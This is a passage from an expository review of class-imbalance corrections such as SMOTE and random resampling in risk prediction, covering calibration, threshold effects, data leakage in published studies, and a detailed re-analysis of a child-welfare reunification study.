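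*Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) tested a correction of this kind in simulations and on records from the International Stroke Trial. Without the correction, models trained on balanced data produced very poor probabilities. This fits *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, which reports strong overestimates of rare outcomes for logistic regression. The corrected models were generally better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and ranked patients equally well.

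The formula is exact only if the model has learned the true probabilities in the balanced data and resampling has kept the proportions of different kinds of cases within each class. Randomly dropping cases keeps those proportions, but may leave too few cases for the model to learn the probabilities. Randomly copying cases also keeps the proportions, but a flexible model may memorise the copies.

SMOTE breaks the second condition, because an interpolated case, (1 − λ)x_i + λx_j, tends to vary less than a real one. If the two parents are unrelated draws from a class with variance v, the variance of the synthetic case is v times the average of (1 − λ)² + λ², which is 2/3. The synthetic cases therefore bunch towards the middle of the class. *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data* (Blagus and Lusa, 2013) gives the same figure for data with many more variables than cases. SMOTE thus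 changes L(x), and a formula that adjusts only the base rate can't undo that change.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, applied the formula to boosted decision trees trained with SMOTE on five public datasets. The formula raised the calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, from 0.090 to 0.096. Fitting a new scale to held-out real cases cut it to 0.026. Liu hypothesizes that the formula failed because of the change within the class. The averages are weak evidence for this hypothesis, because the same kind of model had an error of 0.082 without resampling, so SMOTE had added little error for the formula to remove.

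On one of the datasets, a set of census records, the correction more than doubled the error, from 0.035 to 0.082. This suggests that SMOTE had shifted the scores of real people by much less than the formula assumes. One possible reason is that Liu coded categories as zeros and ones. SMOTE's interpolation turns these into fractions that no real record contains, so the trees could partly separate synthetic records from real ones.

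### One answer for everyone without balancing

On unbalanced data, a model can give every case the same answer even when it is working correctly. If 5% of cases are positive, a case's risk exceeds 50% only if its record is more than 19 times as common among positives as among negatives. Few facts in a case file are that informative. Suppose the only useful one is a previous referral, which is three times as common among families where a child will be harmed as among other families. A referral raises the odds of harm from 1/19 to 3/19, which is a risk of 14%. Every family's risk is then below 50%, so a model that has learned the risks perfectly will predict "negative" for all of them.

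That is also the most accurate set of predictions available. The threshold causes the problem, since the scores still separate families with a previous referral from the others. With some algorithms, the scores don't separate the cases either. Elkan notes that when one class is rare, C4.5, a well-known program for building decision trees, often prunes its tree to a single node that assigns every case to the common class.

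Balancing should prevent a model from giving every case the same answer. In the example, families with a previous referral would now score 75%, and the rest would score below 50%. Even if the records held no information about the outcome, a model trained on balanced data should score everyone close to 50%. Chance patterns in the training data would push some cases slightly above that and others slightly below, so both answers would appear. Moon and colleagues balanced their training data and still obtained models that predicted "reunified" for every test case, so their result needs another explanation.

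A tie is the simplest way a classifier trained on balanced data can give every case the same answer. If a researcher penalises complexity so heavily that the model ignores every feature, all cases get the same score, which should be exactly 0.5. The software's rule for ties, or a rounding error, then determines the answer for all of them.

### Few real cases and many features

Balancing evens out the ratio between the classes but doesn't add real cases. Intharah and colleagues list the shortage of real cases, overlap between the classes and noisy records as separate sources of difficulty. In the 100 invented cases from the first section, SMOTE would add 60 synthetic families to the 20 real ones who were not reunified. The resulting 80 rows would still contain information from only 20 families. A flexible model may fit those rows closely and then misclassify new families of the same kind because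 they fall outside the regions it learned.

Real questionnaire scores are whole numbers, but many synthetic ones are fractions, such as the 3.5 in the earlier example. A decision tree can separate out the rows with fractions and correctly label them all "not reunified". The remaining rows are mostly real families in roughly their original mix of 80 to 20, so the tree classifies them much as it would have without balancing. It does the same with every family in the test set, because they all have whole-number scores. Rounding the synthetic scores, or using the SMOTE variant for categorical data, should reduce the problem.

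Having many features makes the shortage worse. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. With more features than cases, a straight boundary can nearly always separate the training cases perfectly. SMOTE then has no effect on a linear SVM that allows no training errors. SMOTE adds points on the line between two real cases of the same class, and if both cases are on the correct side of the gap, so is every point between them. The added points therefore cannot move the boundary, and the model is identical to the one trained on the unbalanced data.

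Nakayama, Yata and Aoshima (2019), in *Bias-corrected support vector machine with Gaussian kernel*, show how bad that unbalanced model can be. Let V₁ and V₂ be the total variance of the features in each class, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of training cases, and D the squared distance between the class averages. As the number of features grows, and under some conditions on the data, a linear SVM gets nearly every case of class 1 wrong if

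V₁/n₁ − V₂/n₂ > D

and it gets nearly every case of class 2 right. For a rough illustration, take 300 unrelated features, each with a variance of 1, and training classes of 20 and 80. The left side is 300/20 − 300/80, or 11.25. If the classes differed by 0.15 standard deviations on every feature, D would be 300 × 0.15² = 6.75, and the SVM would assign nearly everyone to the common class despite 300 weakly informative features. Randomly dropping cases until each class had 20 would bring the left side to zero.

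Blagus and Lusa likewise found that when there were far more variables than cases, SMOTE did not reduce the bias towards the common class for most classifiers and was less effective than random undersampling.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a new case the majority label of the most similar training cases, fail in the opposite direction. With 300 unrelated features of variance 1, the average squared distance is about 600 between two real cases but about 500 between a real case and a synthetic one, because synthetic cases have only two thirds of the variance. A new case from either class is therefore likely to have mostly synthetic neighbours, all labelled with the rare outcome. Blagus and Lusa advise against combining SMOTE with nearest-neighbour classifiers unless the researcher first reduces the number of variables. With that step, these were the only classifiers that benefited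 substantially from SMOTE in their high-dimensional tests.

### Radial-kernel support vector machines

A radial or Gaussian kernel lets an SVM draw curved boundaries. The machine's output for a new case x is

f(x) = Σ α_i y_i exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2σ²) + b

where x_i is a training case, y_i is +1 or −1 depending on its class, α_i is its learned weight and b is the intercept. The sign of f(x) is the prediction. Each training case influences its surroundings, and the width σ determines how far that influence reaches. At a point far from all the training cases, the sum is close to zero and the prediction is simply the sign of b.

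Almost every new case can count as "far" from the training cases. Two people described by ten unrelated features, each with a variance of 1, have an average squared distance of 20. With the width σ set to 1, the exponential at that distance is about 0.00005. Case notes can yield hundreds of features, so if σ is not adjusted for their number, every test case may be far from every training case.

Keerthi and Lin (2003), in *Asymptotic Behaviors of Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernel*, work out what happens at extreme settings when one class is larger. Besides σ, the user sets C, the penalty for training errors. The SVM assigns the whole space to the common class if C is very small, if σ is very large and C stays fixed, or if σ is very small and C is below a certain limit. If σ is very small and C is large, the machine instead classifies every training case correctly, draws tiny islands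 around the rare ones, and assigns everything else to the common class. The intercept is then

b = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ is the size of the common class. For training classes of 80 and 20 it is 0.6.

Keerthi and Lin exclude training sets with classes of equal size because they are rare in practice, but balancing produces them. If all the cases in such a set are distinct, the formula gives an intercept of zero, and small irregularities in the data determine which answer distant cases get. Keerthi and Lin also exclude duplicates, but the same algebra is easy to repeat with duplicates included. If σ is very small and C is large enough, four copies of one family at the same point have the same effect as one, so n₂ is the number of distinct rare cases. Copying 20 families to make 80 therefore leaves the intercept at 0.6, and a distant case still gets the common outcome. SMOTE's synthetic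 cases may act partly like copies if they lie close together compared with σ.

### When flagging everyone is the cheapest rule

A model can also flag every case because doing so minimises expected cost, which happens whenever even the lowest-risk case has a risk above p*. Elkan describes the limiting case, in which flagging a true negative costs no more than leaving it alone. If parenting classes were free and did no harm to families who didn't need them, the best policy would be to offer them to everyone, and no model would be needed.

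Researchers can get a similar result by accident if they correct for the imbalance twice. Suppose they balance a training set with a 5% base rate and also give positives a weight of 19, calculated from the original counts. Together, the two corrections multiply the predicted odds by 19 × 19 = 361, so a threshold of 0.5 on the score flags every family with a true risk above about 0.3%, which is nearly all of them. The "balanced" setting in *sklearn* avoids this mistake if it is given the resampled data, because it calculates the weights from that data.

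In *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021) used records of more than 30,000 calls to the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They trained a random forest to predict whether a family would be referred again within six months if nobody investigated the call, and flagged the riskiest 25%. They then adjusted the flags to minimize the total loss from errors while keeping the error rates for Black and White families within one percentage point of each other.

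The rule with the lowest weighted total of errors flagged every call when a false negative counted more than twice as much as a false positive, and almost none when a false positive counted more than 1.5 times as much as a false negative. Between those limits, the adjustment left the original flags nearly unchanged.

The adjustment could flag every call even at a ratio of two to one, which is modest for decisions about child safety, because it had access only to the forest's flag and the family's race. It could not separate the safest unflagged calls from the ones just below the cut-off. With the full scores, flagging everyone would be optimal only if even the safest calls were above p*. The fairness requirement did not prevent flagging everyone, since a rule that treats every case identically has equal error rates in every group. Mishler and colleagues would rather build the costs and the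 fairness requirement into the model's training than adjust its flags afterwards.

### Checks that tell the causes apart

The first check is to count how many test cases the model assigned to each class. An accuracy that exactly matches the share of one outcome in the test set suggests that the model gave every case the same answer. The outcome it predicted can help identify the cause. Nearest-neighbour models trained after SMOTE and models with excessive weights on the rare class predict the rare outcome, while most other causes lead to the common one.

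The next check is a histogram of the scores, with a separate colour for each true outcome. For an SVM, the scores are the values of f(x), and the usual threshold is 0. A single spike means that differences between the test cases barely affect the score. A wide spread on one side of the threshold means that they do affect it, and that the threshold or intercept may be in the wrong place.

Training error should be measured only on the real training cases, since synthetic rows can make it look too low. If a model is nearly perfect on those cases but gives every test case the same answer, it has memorised the training cases or separated them in a way that doesn't work on the test set. If it gives the same answer to every case in both sets, that points to a model that is too simple, a threshold that no case reaches, or very unequal weights on the two kinds of error.

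Finally, the researcher can calculate J at every possible threshold. The table shows the pattern to expect from each cause, although several causes may apply to a real model.

| Cause | Usual answer | Test scores | Real training cases | J as the threshold moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signal, no balancing | Common outcome | Spread, on one side | Same answer | Rises above 0 |
| Model ignores every feature | Either | One spike | Same answer | 0 throughout |
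| Flexible model, few real rare cases | Common outcome | Mostly on one side | Few errors | Low or moderate |
| Linear SVM, many features | Common outcome | Spread, on one side | Few or no errors | Can rise well above 0 |
| Nearest neighbours after SMOTE, many features | Rare outcome | Close to the rare-outcome end | Many errors on the common class | Low |
| Radial SVM, very small σ, large C | Usually common outcome | Spike at the intercept | No errors | Near 0 |
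| Excessive weight on the rare class | Rare outcome | Spread, on one side | Same answer | Rises above 0 |

The best J from such a sweep overstates how well the threshold works, because it is the highest of many values. With 80 test cases of one outcome and 20 of the other, an uninformative score reaches a best J of about 0.15 on average, and of about 0.3 or more roughly one time in 20. A researcher who finds a promising threshold this way should therefore keep it unchanged and measure J again on real cases that were not used to choose it.

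## What experiments and surveys of published studies show about balancing

In theory, balancing the training data by randomly dropping or copying cases shifts a model's scores but doesn't change how it ranks the cases. Experimental results mostly match this. Balancing usually makes predicted probabilities worse and does little to improve the ranking, at least with strong learning algorithms such as random forests. It does improve performance measures that depend on a threshold of 0.5, but moving the threshold improves them too. Many published studies report much larger benefits, partly because the researchers balanced the data before splitting them into training and test sets.

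### Four measures

The experiments rely mainly on four measures. Higher is better for the first three, and lower is better for the Brier score.

| Measure | Definition | Score of a predictor that ignores the case | Depends on the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | Chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one | 0.5 | No |
| PR-AUC | Area under the curve of precision against recall | About π, the base rate | No |
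| G-mean | √(true positive rate × specificity) | 0 if it always gives the same answer | Yes |
| Brier score | Average of (predicted probability − outcome)², with the outcome coded 1 or 0 | π(1 − π) if it gives everyone the base rate | No |

The AUC in earlier sections is ROC-AUC. PR-AUC is hard to interpret without the base rate. A PR-AUC of 0.13 is about three times that of random ranking if 4% of cases are positive, while a PR-AUC of 0.97 is only slightly better than random if 93% are positive.

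The G-mean is the square root of the true positive rate times the specificity, so it is high only when both are high. The hypothetical reunification model from the first section has a true positive rate of 90% and a specificity of 40%, which gives a G-mean of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.60.

The Brier score penalises probabilities that are far from what happened. If a model gives a child a 70% chance of going home, the penalty is 0.09 if the child does and 0.49 if not. A low Brier score is easier to get when the outcome is rare. A model that gives everyone the base rate as their probability scores 0.16 when the base rate is 80% and 0.048 when it is 5%. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, therefore advise comparing Brier scores only between models developed at the same base rate.

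### Ten clinical datasets

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) trained risk models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. The tasks ranged from finding undiagnosed diabetes to predicting death in intensive care, and the rarer outcome made up between 1.9% and 34.9% of cases. They trained each model on the original data, and again after making the classes equal by dropping cases, copying cases or using SMOTE. They changed nothing else and kept the natural mix of outcomes in the test data.

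Balancing did not improve the ranking. The typical change in ROC-AUC was −0.002 after copying, −0.004 after dropping and −0.01 after SMOTE. PR-AUC fell by a median of about 0.01 after copying or dropping and 0.03 after SMOTE, going by the results for individual models. (The article's text gives a fall of 0.1 for copying and dropping, which looks like a misprint.)

Balancing raised the Brier score by between 0.029 and 0.080, depending on the method, which is a large increase when the outcome is rare. One of the diabetes models, for a population in which 4% had the disease, scored 0.027 without balancing, 0.043 after SMOTE, 0.162 after copying records of people with diabetes and 0.184 after dropping records of people without it. Predicting a 4% risk for everyone would have scored 0.038, so all three balanced versions gave less accurate probabilities than this constant prediction. Their ROC-AUC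 was 0.82 or 0.83, almost the same as without balancing.

ROC-AUC clearly improved in only one case. For a random forest that predicted low blood sugar from millions of intensive-care measurements, dropping cases raised ROC-AUC from 0.88 to 0.91, but PR-AUC fell from 0.22 to 0.19 and the Brier score rose from 0.016 to 0.118.

Andersen and colleagues also report a calibration intercept for each model. It is 0 when the predicted probabilities are right on average, negative when they are too high and positive when they are too low. The intercept is in log-odds, so a value of −2.08 means the predicted odds are about eight times too high. The odds formula in the previous section implies that the intercept after full balancing should be ln(π / (1 − π)). The table compares this prediction with some of the measured values.

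| Task and model | Base rate | Predicted | After dropping | After copying | After SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving sepsis, boosted trees | 92.6% | 2.53 | 2.54 | 2.53 | 2.54 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Raised ketones, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −1.38 | −1.32 | −1.27 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
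| Death within 48 hours, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

The first three rows match the formula closely for every method, including SMOTE. The sepsis model used only three facts about each patient, and logistic regression is too simple to pick out individual cases. The positive class in the sepsis model was the more common one, as it is when researchers predict reunification, and balancing made the predicted probabilities far too low.

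In the last two rows, the boosted trees had more features and could fit the training data more closely. Dropping cases still shifted their scores by about the predicted amount. SMOTE shifted them much less, as did copying cases in the last row. The trees had probably learned to recognise the copies and synthetic cases, which may also be why the correction formula failed in Liu's tests of SMOTE.

The comparison for cardiovascular death is doubtful. The "original" model had a Brier score of 0.201 and an intercept of −3.30 at a base rate of about 3%, which suggests that someone had already balanced it, perhaps with class weights. Andersen and colleagues also tested only full balance, and they note that a milder ratio, such as one to four, might distort the probabilities less.

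### Earlier studies of simulated and real patients

Ruben van den Goorbergh and three colleagues found much the same for logistic regression in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022). One of their examples used records of 3,369 women with tumours in or near the ovaries, about 20% of which were malignant. ROC-AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing.

At a threshold of 0.5, the unbalanced model detected 31% of the cancers with a specificity of 96%, giving a G-mean of 0.55. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of cancers in the training data, had about the same effect as balancing. Either way, the model detected about 70% to 75% of the cancers with a specificity of about 75%, and the G-mean rose to about 0.74. Someone who saw only the G-mean after balancing might have thought the model had become much better at distinguishing women with cancer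 from women without it.

Balancing also made the models less useful for deciding whom to treat. The researchers measured this with net benefit, which adds 1 for each true positive, subtracts t / (1 − t) for each false positive, and divides the total by the number of patients. The threshold t is the risk above which a patient gets treatment. At thresholds of 30% or more, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, so treating nobody would have been better. Their risk estimates were too high, which put too many healthy women above the threshold.

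The team then simulated 24 situations 2,000 times each. Balancing did not raise the median ROC-AUC in any of them. When 1% of cases were positive, the typical model trained without balancing had a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100% at a threshold of 0.5, because it classified practically every case as negative. Lowering the threshold was enough to fix this.

Carriero and colleagues extended the simulations to six learning algorithms, including random forests and radial-kernel support vector machines. They varied the base rate, the number of features and the amount of training data, and created 2,000 datasets for each of 18 combinations. In all 18, models trained without balancing were at least as well calibrated as balanced models. Recalibrating the balanced models did not always fix their calibration. The method used shifts every prediction by the same amount in log-odds, so it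 could not correct predictions that were too extreme or not extreme enough.

Liu is less concerned about SMOTE, which raised the average calibration error of tree-based models only from 0.052 to 0.061 on five public datasets, while average ROC-AUC rose from 0.850 to 0.867. Dropping cases raised the average calibration error to 0.186. In a dataset with 70 negatives for every positive, it raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395.

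Liu attributes that extreme result mainly to the tiny training set, about 50 cases, because another balanced sample of the same size did just as badly. But balancing shifts the scores in both samples equally, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the shift from that of the small sample. A model that had learned nothing from balanced data would give everyone a risk of about 50%. The true rate in this dataset was 1.4%, so the calibration error would be about 0.49, and the shift alone could account for the whole result.

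### A benchmark of SMOTE on 110 datasets

Intharah and colleagues ran a much broader comparison for their November 2026 survey. They tested six algorithms on 110 public datasets, ranging from single decision trees to gradient boosting, which builds many small trees in sequence. They used cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and tests on each part in turn, and resampled only the training parts. SMOTE needs a minimum number of rare cases, so the comparison below covers 106 datasets, or 636 dataset-algorithm pairs.

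| Measure | Share of pairs in which SMOTE beat no resampling |
|---|---|
| G-mean | 83.5% |
| F1 | 61.8% |
| ROC-AUC | 49.7% |
| PR-AUC | 34.3% |

SMOTE also worsened the Brier score in 470 of the 636 pairs (74%). It therefore looks very good when judged by the G-mean, but it makes no overall difference to ROC-AUC and usually worsens the other two measures in the earlier table. As in the ovarian cancer example, balancing can move many cases across the 0.5 threshold, which raises the true positive rate and lowers specificity. If specificity was close to 100% before balancing, the G-mean rises even when the ranking hasn't changed.

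A researcher can get the same benefit more simply by adjusting the classification threshold. Intharah and colleagues also trained models on unbalanced data and chose the threshold that gave the best G-mean within the training set. For random forests and gradient boosting, the G-mean on test data was then typically 0.04 higher than with SMOTE. This comparison somewhat favours the tuned threshold, because it was chosen to maximise G-mean, while SMOTE used a threshold of 0.5. Still, it shows that a good G-mean doesn't require synthetic cases. With the same two algorithms, class weights did about as well as SMOTE on all four measures, and none of the nine SMOTE variants tested beat original SMOTE on ROC-AUC or PR-AUC.

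SMOTE did no better with TabPFN, a newer kind of model that is trained in advance on millions of synthetic tables and can then predict outcomes in a new table without further training. On 38 tasks, SMOTE lowered TabPFN's ROC-AUC by a median of 0.017 and its PR-AUC by 0.032, and raised its Brier score by 0.012.

Papers that propose SMOTE variants report more favourable results. Of the 69 studies in the survey's collection that propose a method for unbalanced data, 68 report that their own method is the best overall. In about half of the collection's 71 empirical studies, the researchers chose settings after looking at results on the evaluation data, which favours whichever method they tried hardest to improve. The one study that registered its protocol in advance found its new method no better than class weights, copying cases or leaving the data unchanged. None of the 71 studies measured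 calibration.

### When balancing may help

The best evidence in favour of SMOTE comes from Kovács (2019), who had no stake in any of the methods and compared 85 ways of creating synthetic cases on 104 datasets. According to Intharah and colleagues, average ROC-AUC was higher with SMOTE than without resampling for all four algorithms in that study, which were a support vector machine, a decision tree, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. It rose from 0.857 to 0.900 for the support vector machine and from 0.812 to 0.881 for the decision tree, and these gains are large enough to matter.

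The choice of algorithm probably explains part of the disagreement. A single decision tree may stop splitting when few rare cases remain, which gives many different cases the same score. Balancing makes the tree split further, which can improve its ranking. Random forests and gradient boosting combine many trees and often rank cases well without balancing. Kovács did not test random forests, gradient boosting, class weights or a tuned threshold. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2022 preprint in which Elor and Averbuch-Elor compared weak and strong algorithms and found that balancing helped only the weak ones.

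Kovács also compared averages, whereas Intharah and colleagues counted wins. A few large gains can raise an average even if SMOTE makes no difference or slightly worsens results on most datasets. This could explain why SMOTE won only half of the ROC-AUC comparisons in the survey's benchmark, even though four of its six algorithms were fairly simple.

Liu's results fit this explanation less well, because average ROC-AUC rose with SMOTE for strong algorithms. But Liu used only five datasets, one with 34 positive cases, so a chance improvement on that dataset could have moved the average.

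Balancing may therefore help an agency that wants a single decision tree, perhaps because caseworkers can read it, but it probably won't help one that uses a random forest. In both cases, it makes sense to compare the balanced model with an unbalanced one that has a deliberately chosen threshold.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from medicine or general-purpose public datasets, and social-service records differ in ways that could matter. They often contain long case notes, which researchers turn into hundreds of features. Of the datasets that Intharah and colleagues catalogued with a stated size, half had nine features or fewer. Only five datasets in the survey's benchmark had at least 100 features. On these, SMOTE won 24 of the 30 comparisons by G-mean, 18 by ROC-AUC and 9 by PR-AUC, which is roughly the same pattern as before but from very little data. The shift in probabilities should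 carry over to social services, since it follows from the change in class mix, whatever the subject. Balancing is much less certain to improve the ranking of a few hundred families.

### How near-perfect scores collapsed

All the experiments above resampled only the training data. Many published studies instead balance the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. In the first section, this mistake produced an AUC of 0.95 on random points. It also affected a whole line of research on premature birth.

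These studies used a public database of 300 recordings of electrical activity in the womb, which doctors had made with electrodes on the mother's abdomen. In 262 cases the baby arrived at term, and in 38 it was premature. A researcher who applies SMOTE before splitting these recordings gets a misleading result in four steps:

1. SMOTE creates 224 synthetic premature cases, so that both classes have 262. Each synthetic case has two real parents, so each of the 38 real cases becomes a parent about 12 times.
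2. The researcher divides all 524 cases at random into ten parts and uses each part in turn for testing. A typical test part has about 26 cases with the label "premature", of which only about four are real.
3. When a real premature case is in the test part, about nine tenths of its synthetic offspring are in the training data with the correct label. When a synthetic case is in the test part, both its parents are usually in the training data.
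4. A flexible model can then get the test cases right by matching them to close relatives, even if it has learned nothing about premature birth that would apply to another woman.

Vandewiele and colleagues found 24 studies that applied machine learning to this database and rebuilt 11 that they suspected of making this mistake. They could get close to the published scores only by oversampling before the split. The table gives the AUC for five of the studies.

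| Algorithm | Published | Rebuilt, oversampling before the split | Rebuilt, oversampling after the split | Rebuilt, no oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Boosted classifier (AdaBoost) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Neural network | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

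In all 11 studies, oversampling after the split, which is the correct order, raised the AUC by 0.02 to 0.11, to between 0.47 and 0.62. This gives some support to Kovács's view, but the models were still poor, and all 11 results depend on the same 38 premature births.

These researchers had a clear reason to use SMOTE. *Prediction of Preterm Deliveries from EHG Signals Using Machine Learning*, a paper on this database, reports that without it no AUC was above 0.61 and most of the classifiers had a sensitivity of 0%. Those classifiers labeled all or nearly all births as term, and labeling every birth that way is correct about 87% of the time in this database.

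The recordings may still be useful despite the collapse, because Vandewiele and colleagues did not try to select the best features. *Combination of Feature Selection and Resampling Methods to Predict Preterm Birth*, by a different group, criticises the same leak and reports an AUC of 0.945 without resampling the final training data. It used an automated search to choose the features, which can also overfit when there are few premature births, so this result needs testing on new patients.

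Readers can sometimes detect the mistake without rebuilding a model. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) describes numerical checks of whether published scores are possible for a given dataset, and applies them to the premature-birth studies. Suppose a model makes one prediction for each of the 38 real premature cases. Its sensitivity could be 36/38 (94.7%) or 37/38 (97.4%) but nothing in between, so a reported 96% must have come from testing on something else. Averaging over several test parts allows more values, so in practice a computer has to check many combinations.

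### How common the mistakes are

Intharah and colleagues also looked at how people use SMOTE and similar methods in practice. Their search found 14,738 papers that applied existing resampling methods to a problem. They randomly sampled equal numbers of these papers from three periods and obtained the full text of 110. AI systems coded the papers twice, independently, and agreed on 96% of the items about safeguards. The researchers then checked a sample of the final codes.

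| What the 110 papers did | Papers |
|---|---|
| Resampled the whole dataset before splitting it | 46 |
| Said that they resampled only the training data | 41 |
| Did not say | 23 |
| Reported results on resampled test data | 46 |
| Reported accuracy | 92 |
| Reported ROC-AUC | 48 |
| Reported PR-AUC | 2 |
| Assessed calibration | 2 |
| Included the same model without resampling | 55 |
| Tried class weights or a tuned threshold | 9 |

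The 46 papers that resampled before splitting are 42% of the sample. The sample greatly underrepresents recent papers, which made this mistake less often, so the survey's weighted estimate for the literature is lower, at 37% (95% interval 25.6% to 48.4%). The true share could be higher, since some of the 23 papers that didn't report whether they resampled before splitting may have done so.

In the 46 papers with resampled test data, accuracy and precision were calculated on an artificial class mix, and readers can't correct them for the real base rate if the test data include synthetic cases. Half of the 110 papers also didn't report results for the same model without resampling, so their readers can't tell whether balancing helped.

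These habits matter because many of the models are meant to inform decisions about people, such as patients, students or borrowers. This was true of 137 of the 289 applications in the wider sample. Medicine was the largest field, and the survey gives no separate figure for social services. Of the 110 papers read in full, six tested the model on data from another source, and none reported results from actual use.

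## A published study examined in detail: predicting reunification from risk scores and case notes

Moon and colleagues avoided the most serious mistake in the surveys by splitting their data before applying SMOTE, so they measured their error rates on real families. They also reported enough figures for a reader to rebuild every count, and those counts support their conclusion that none of the models is good enough to use. However, the test sets contain too few children who stayed in care to show that risk scores are irrelevant to reunification, or that caseworkers' notes predict it better.

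### The families and their records

The researchers started with 12,576 case notes on 471 families and discharge records for 339. They could match notes to an outcome for 277 families.

The risk scores come from two questionnaires. In the Adult Adolescent Parenting Inventory (AAPI), parents answer questions about their attitudes to raising children. Scores run from 1 to 10, and 1 to 3 counts as high risk. In the North Carolina Family Assessment Scale (NCFAS), caseworkers rate areas such as family safety, parental capabilities and readiness for reunification from −3 to +2, where 0 means adequate. The agency uses both questionnaires when a family enters the program and again when it leaves.

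The models used the scores from both dates, so they had information from the end of each case. That should have made prediction easier than for a caseworker halfway through. Moon and colleagues rightly say that this makes the poor results more striking.

Many of the 277 families lacked complete scores. Some parents refused, and caseworkers could not reach others who were in hospital, in prison or living in another state. Caseworkers also judged some families' needs too low to justify an assessment. Complete AAPI scores existed for 145 families, complete NCFAS scores for 221, and both for 133. Outcomes for the families with scores may therefore be easier or harder to predict than outcomes for all 277.

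The case notes averaged 3,299 words per family. The researchers turned them into numbers with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that often occur together. They chose 19 topics, and the program estimated how much of each family's notes belonged to each one. Topics included arranging visits and getting furniture and kitchen appliances. This method reduces thousands of words to 19 proportions and ignores word order, so the notes could contain useful information even if the topics predict poorly.

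### How the researchers trained 14 models

Moon and colleagues tried seven combinations of data: each questionnaire alone, the two together, the topics alone, and the topics added to each of the first three. They trained a random forest and a radial-kernel support vector machine (SVM) on each, which makes 14 models.

The researchers first gave every possible questionnaire score its own yes-or-no column. This discards the order of the scores, so a model has to learn from the data that −3 is closer to −2 than to +2. They then split the families 70/30, applied SMOTE to the training set, and used principal component analysis, which replaces many columns with fewer combinations of them that preserve most of the variation. This method does not use the outcome, so it may discard a column that varies little but predicts reunification well.

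SMOTE expanded the AAPI training set from 101 families to 1,000 rows, half of them labeled "not reunified". If about the same share of families stayed apart as in the test set, those 500 rows came from about 14 real families.

### Rebuilding the counts

The paper reports rates but not counts, though the test sets are small enough to work out the counts from the rates. For the AAPI data, 30% of 145 families is 43.5, so the test set should have 43 or 44 families. The SVM's accuracy of 0.864 is 38/44 rounded to three decimals, and no whole number of correct predictions out of 43 gives that figure. Its false positive rate was 1 and its false negative rate 0, so it predicted "reunified" for everyone. The 38 correct predictions must therefore be the 38 reunified families, and the other six were not reunified. The random forest's rates also fit these counts, since its false positive rate of 0.833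 is 5/6 and its false negative rate of 0.026 is 1/38.

The same reasoning applies to all 14 models. The counts and values of Youden's J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) in this table are derived from the published rates. "Found" means the model correctly predicted "not reunified", and "misjudged" means it predicted this for a family that was reunified.

| Data | Algorithm | Not reunified: found | Reunified: misjudged | Accuracy | J |
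|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAPI | SVM | 0 of 6 | 0 of 38 | 86.4% | 0 |
| AAPI | Random forest | 1 of 6 | 1 of 38 | 86.4% | 0.14 |
| NCFAS | SVM | 0 of 11 | 0 of 56 | 83.6% | 0 |
| NCFAS | Random forest | 1 of 11 | 3 of 56 | 80.6% | 0.04 |
| AAPI + NCFAS | SVM | 0 of 7 | 0 of 33 | 82.5% | 0 |
| AAPI + NCFAS | Random forest | 0 of 7 | 0 of 33 | 82.5% | 0 |
| Topics | SVM | 4 of 14 | 20 of 70 | 64.3% | 0 |
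| Topics | Random forest | 5 of 14 | 16 of 70 | 70.2% | 0.13 |
| AAPI + topics | SVM | 0 of 6 | 1 of 38 | 84.1% | −0.03 |
| AAPI + topics | Random forest | 0 of 6 | 1 of 38 | 84.1% | −0.03 |
| NCFAS + topics | SVM | 1 of 11 | 3 of 56 | 80.6% | 0.04 |
| NCFAS + topics | Random forest | 0 of 11 | 2 of 56 | 80.6% | −0.04 |
| All three | SVM | 0 of 7 | 0 of 33 | 82.5% | 0 |
| All three | Random forest | 0 of 7 | 1 of 33 | 80.0% | −0.03 |

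The table also confirms that the researchers balanced only the training data, although their caption suggests otherwise. The AAPI SVM had an accuracy of 86.4%, but it would have been 50% on a balanced test set.

Five of the 14 models predicted the same outcome for every family. Four others identified none of the families that stayed apart and wrongly predicted that one or two reunified families would stay apart. An agency that saw only the accuracy column would probably choose one of the two AAPI models, one of which never predicts "not reunified".

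### Do case notes predict better than risk scores?

Moon and colleagues highlight two random forests, the most accurate model using only AAPI risk scores and the most accurate using only case-note topics. The AAPI forest has a specificity of 16.7% and the topic forest 35.7%, so the topic forest correctly identified about twice the share of families that were not reunified. The researchers infer that case notes may give some indication of who will not be reunified, although they call the signals weak.

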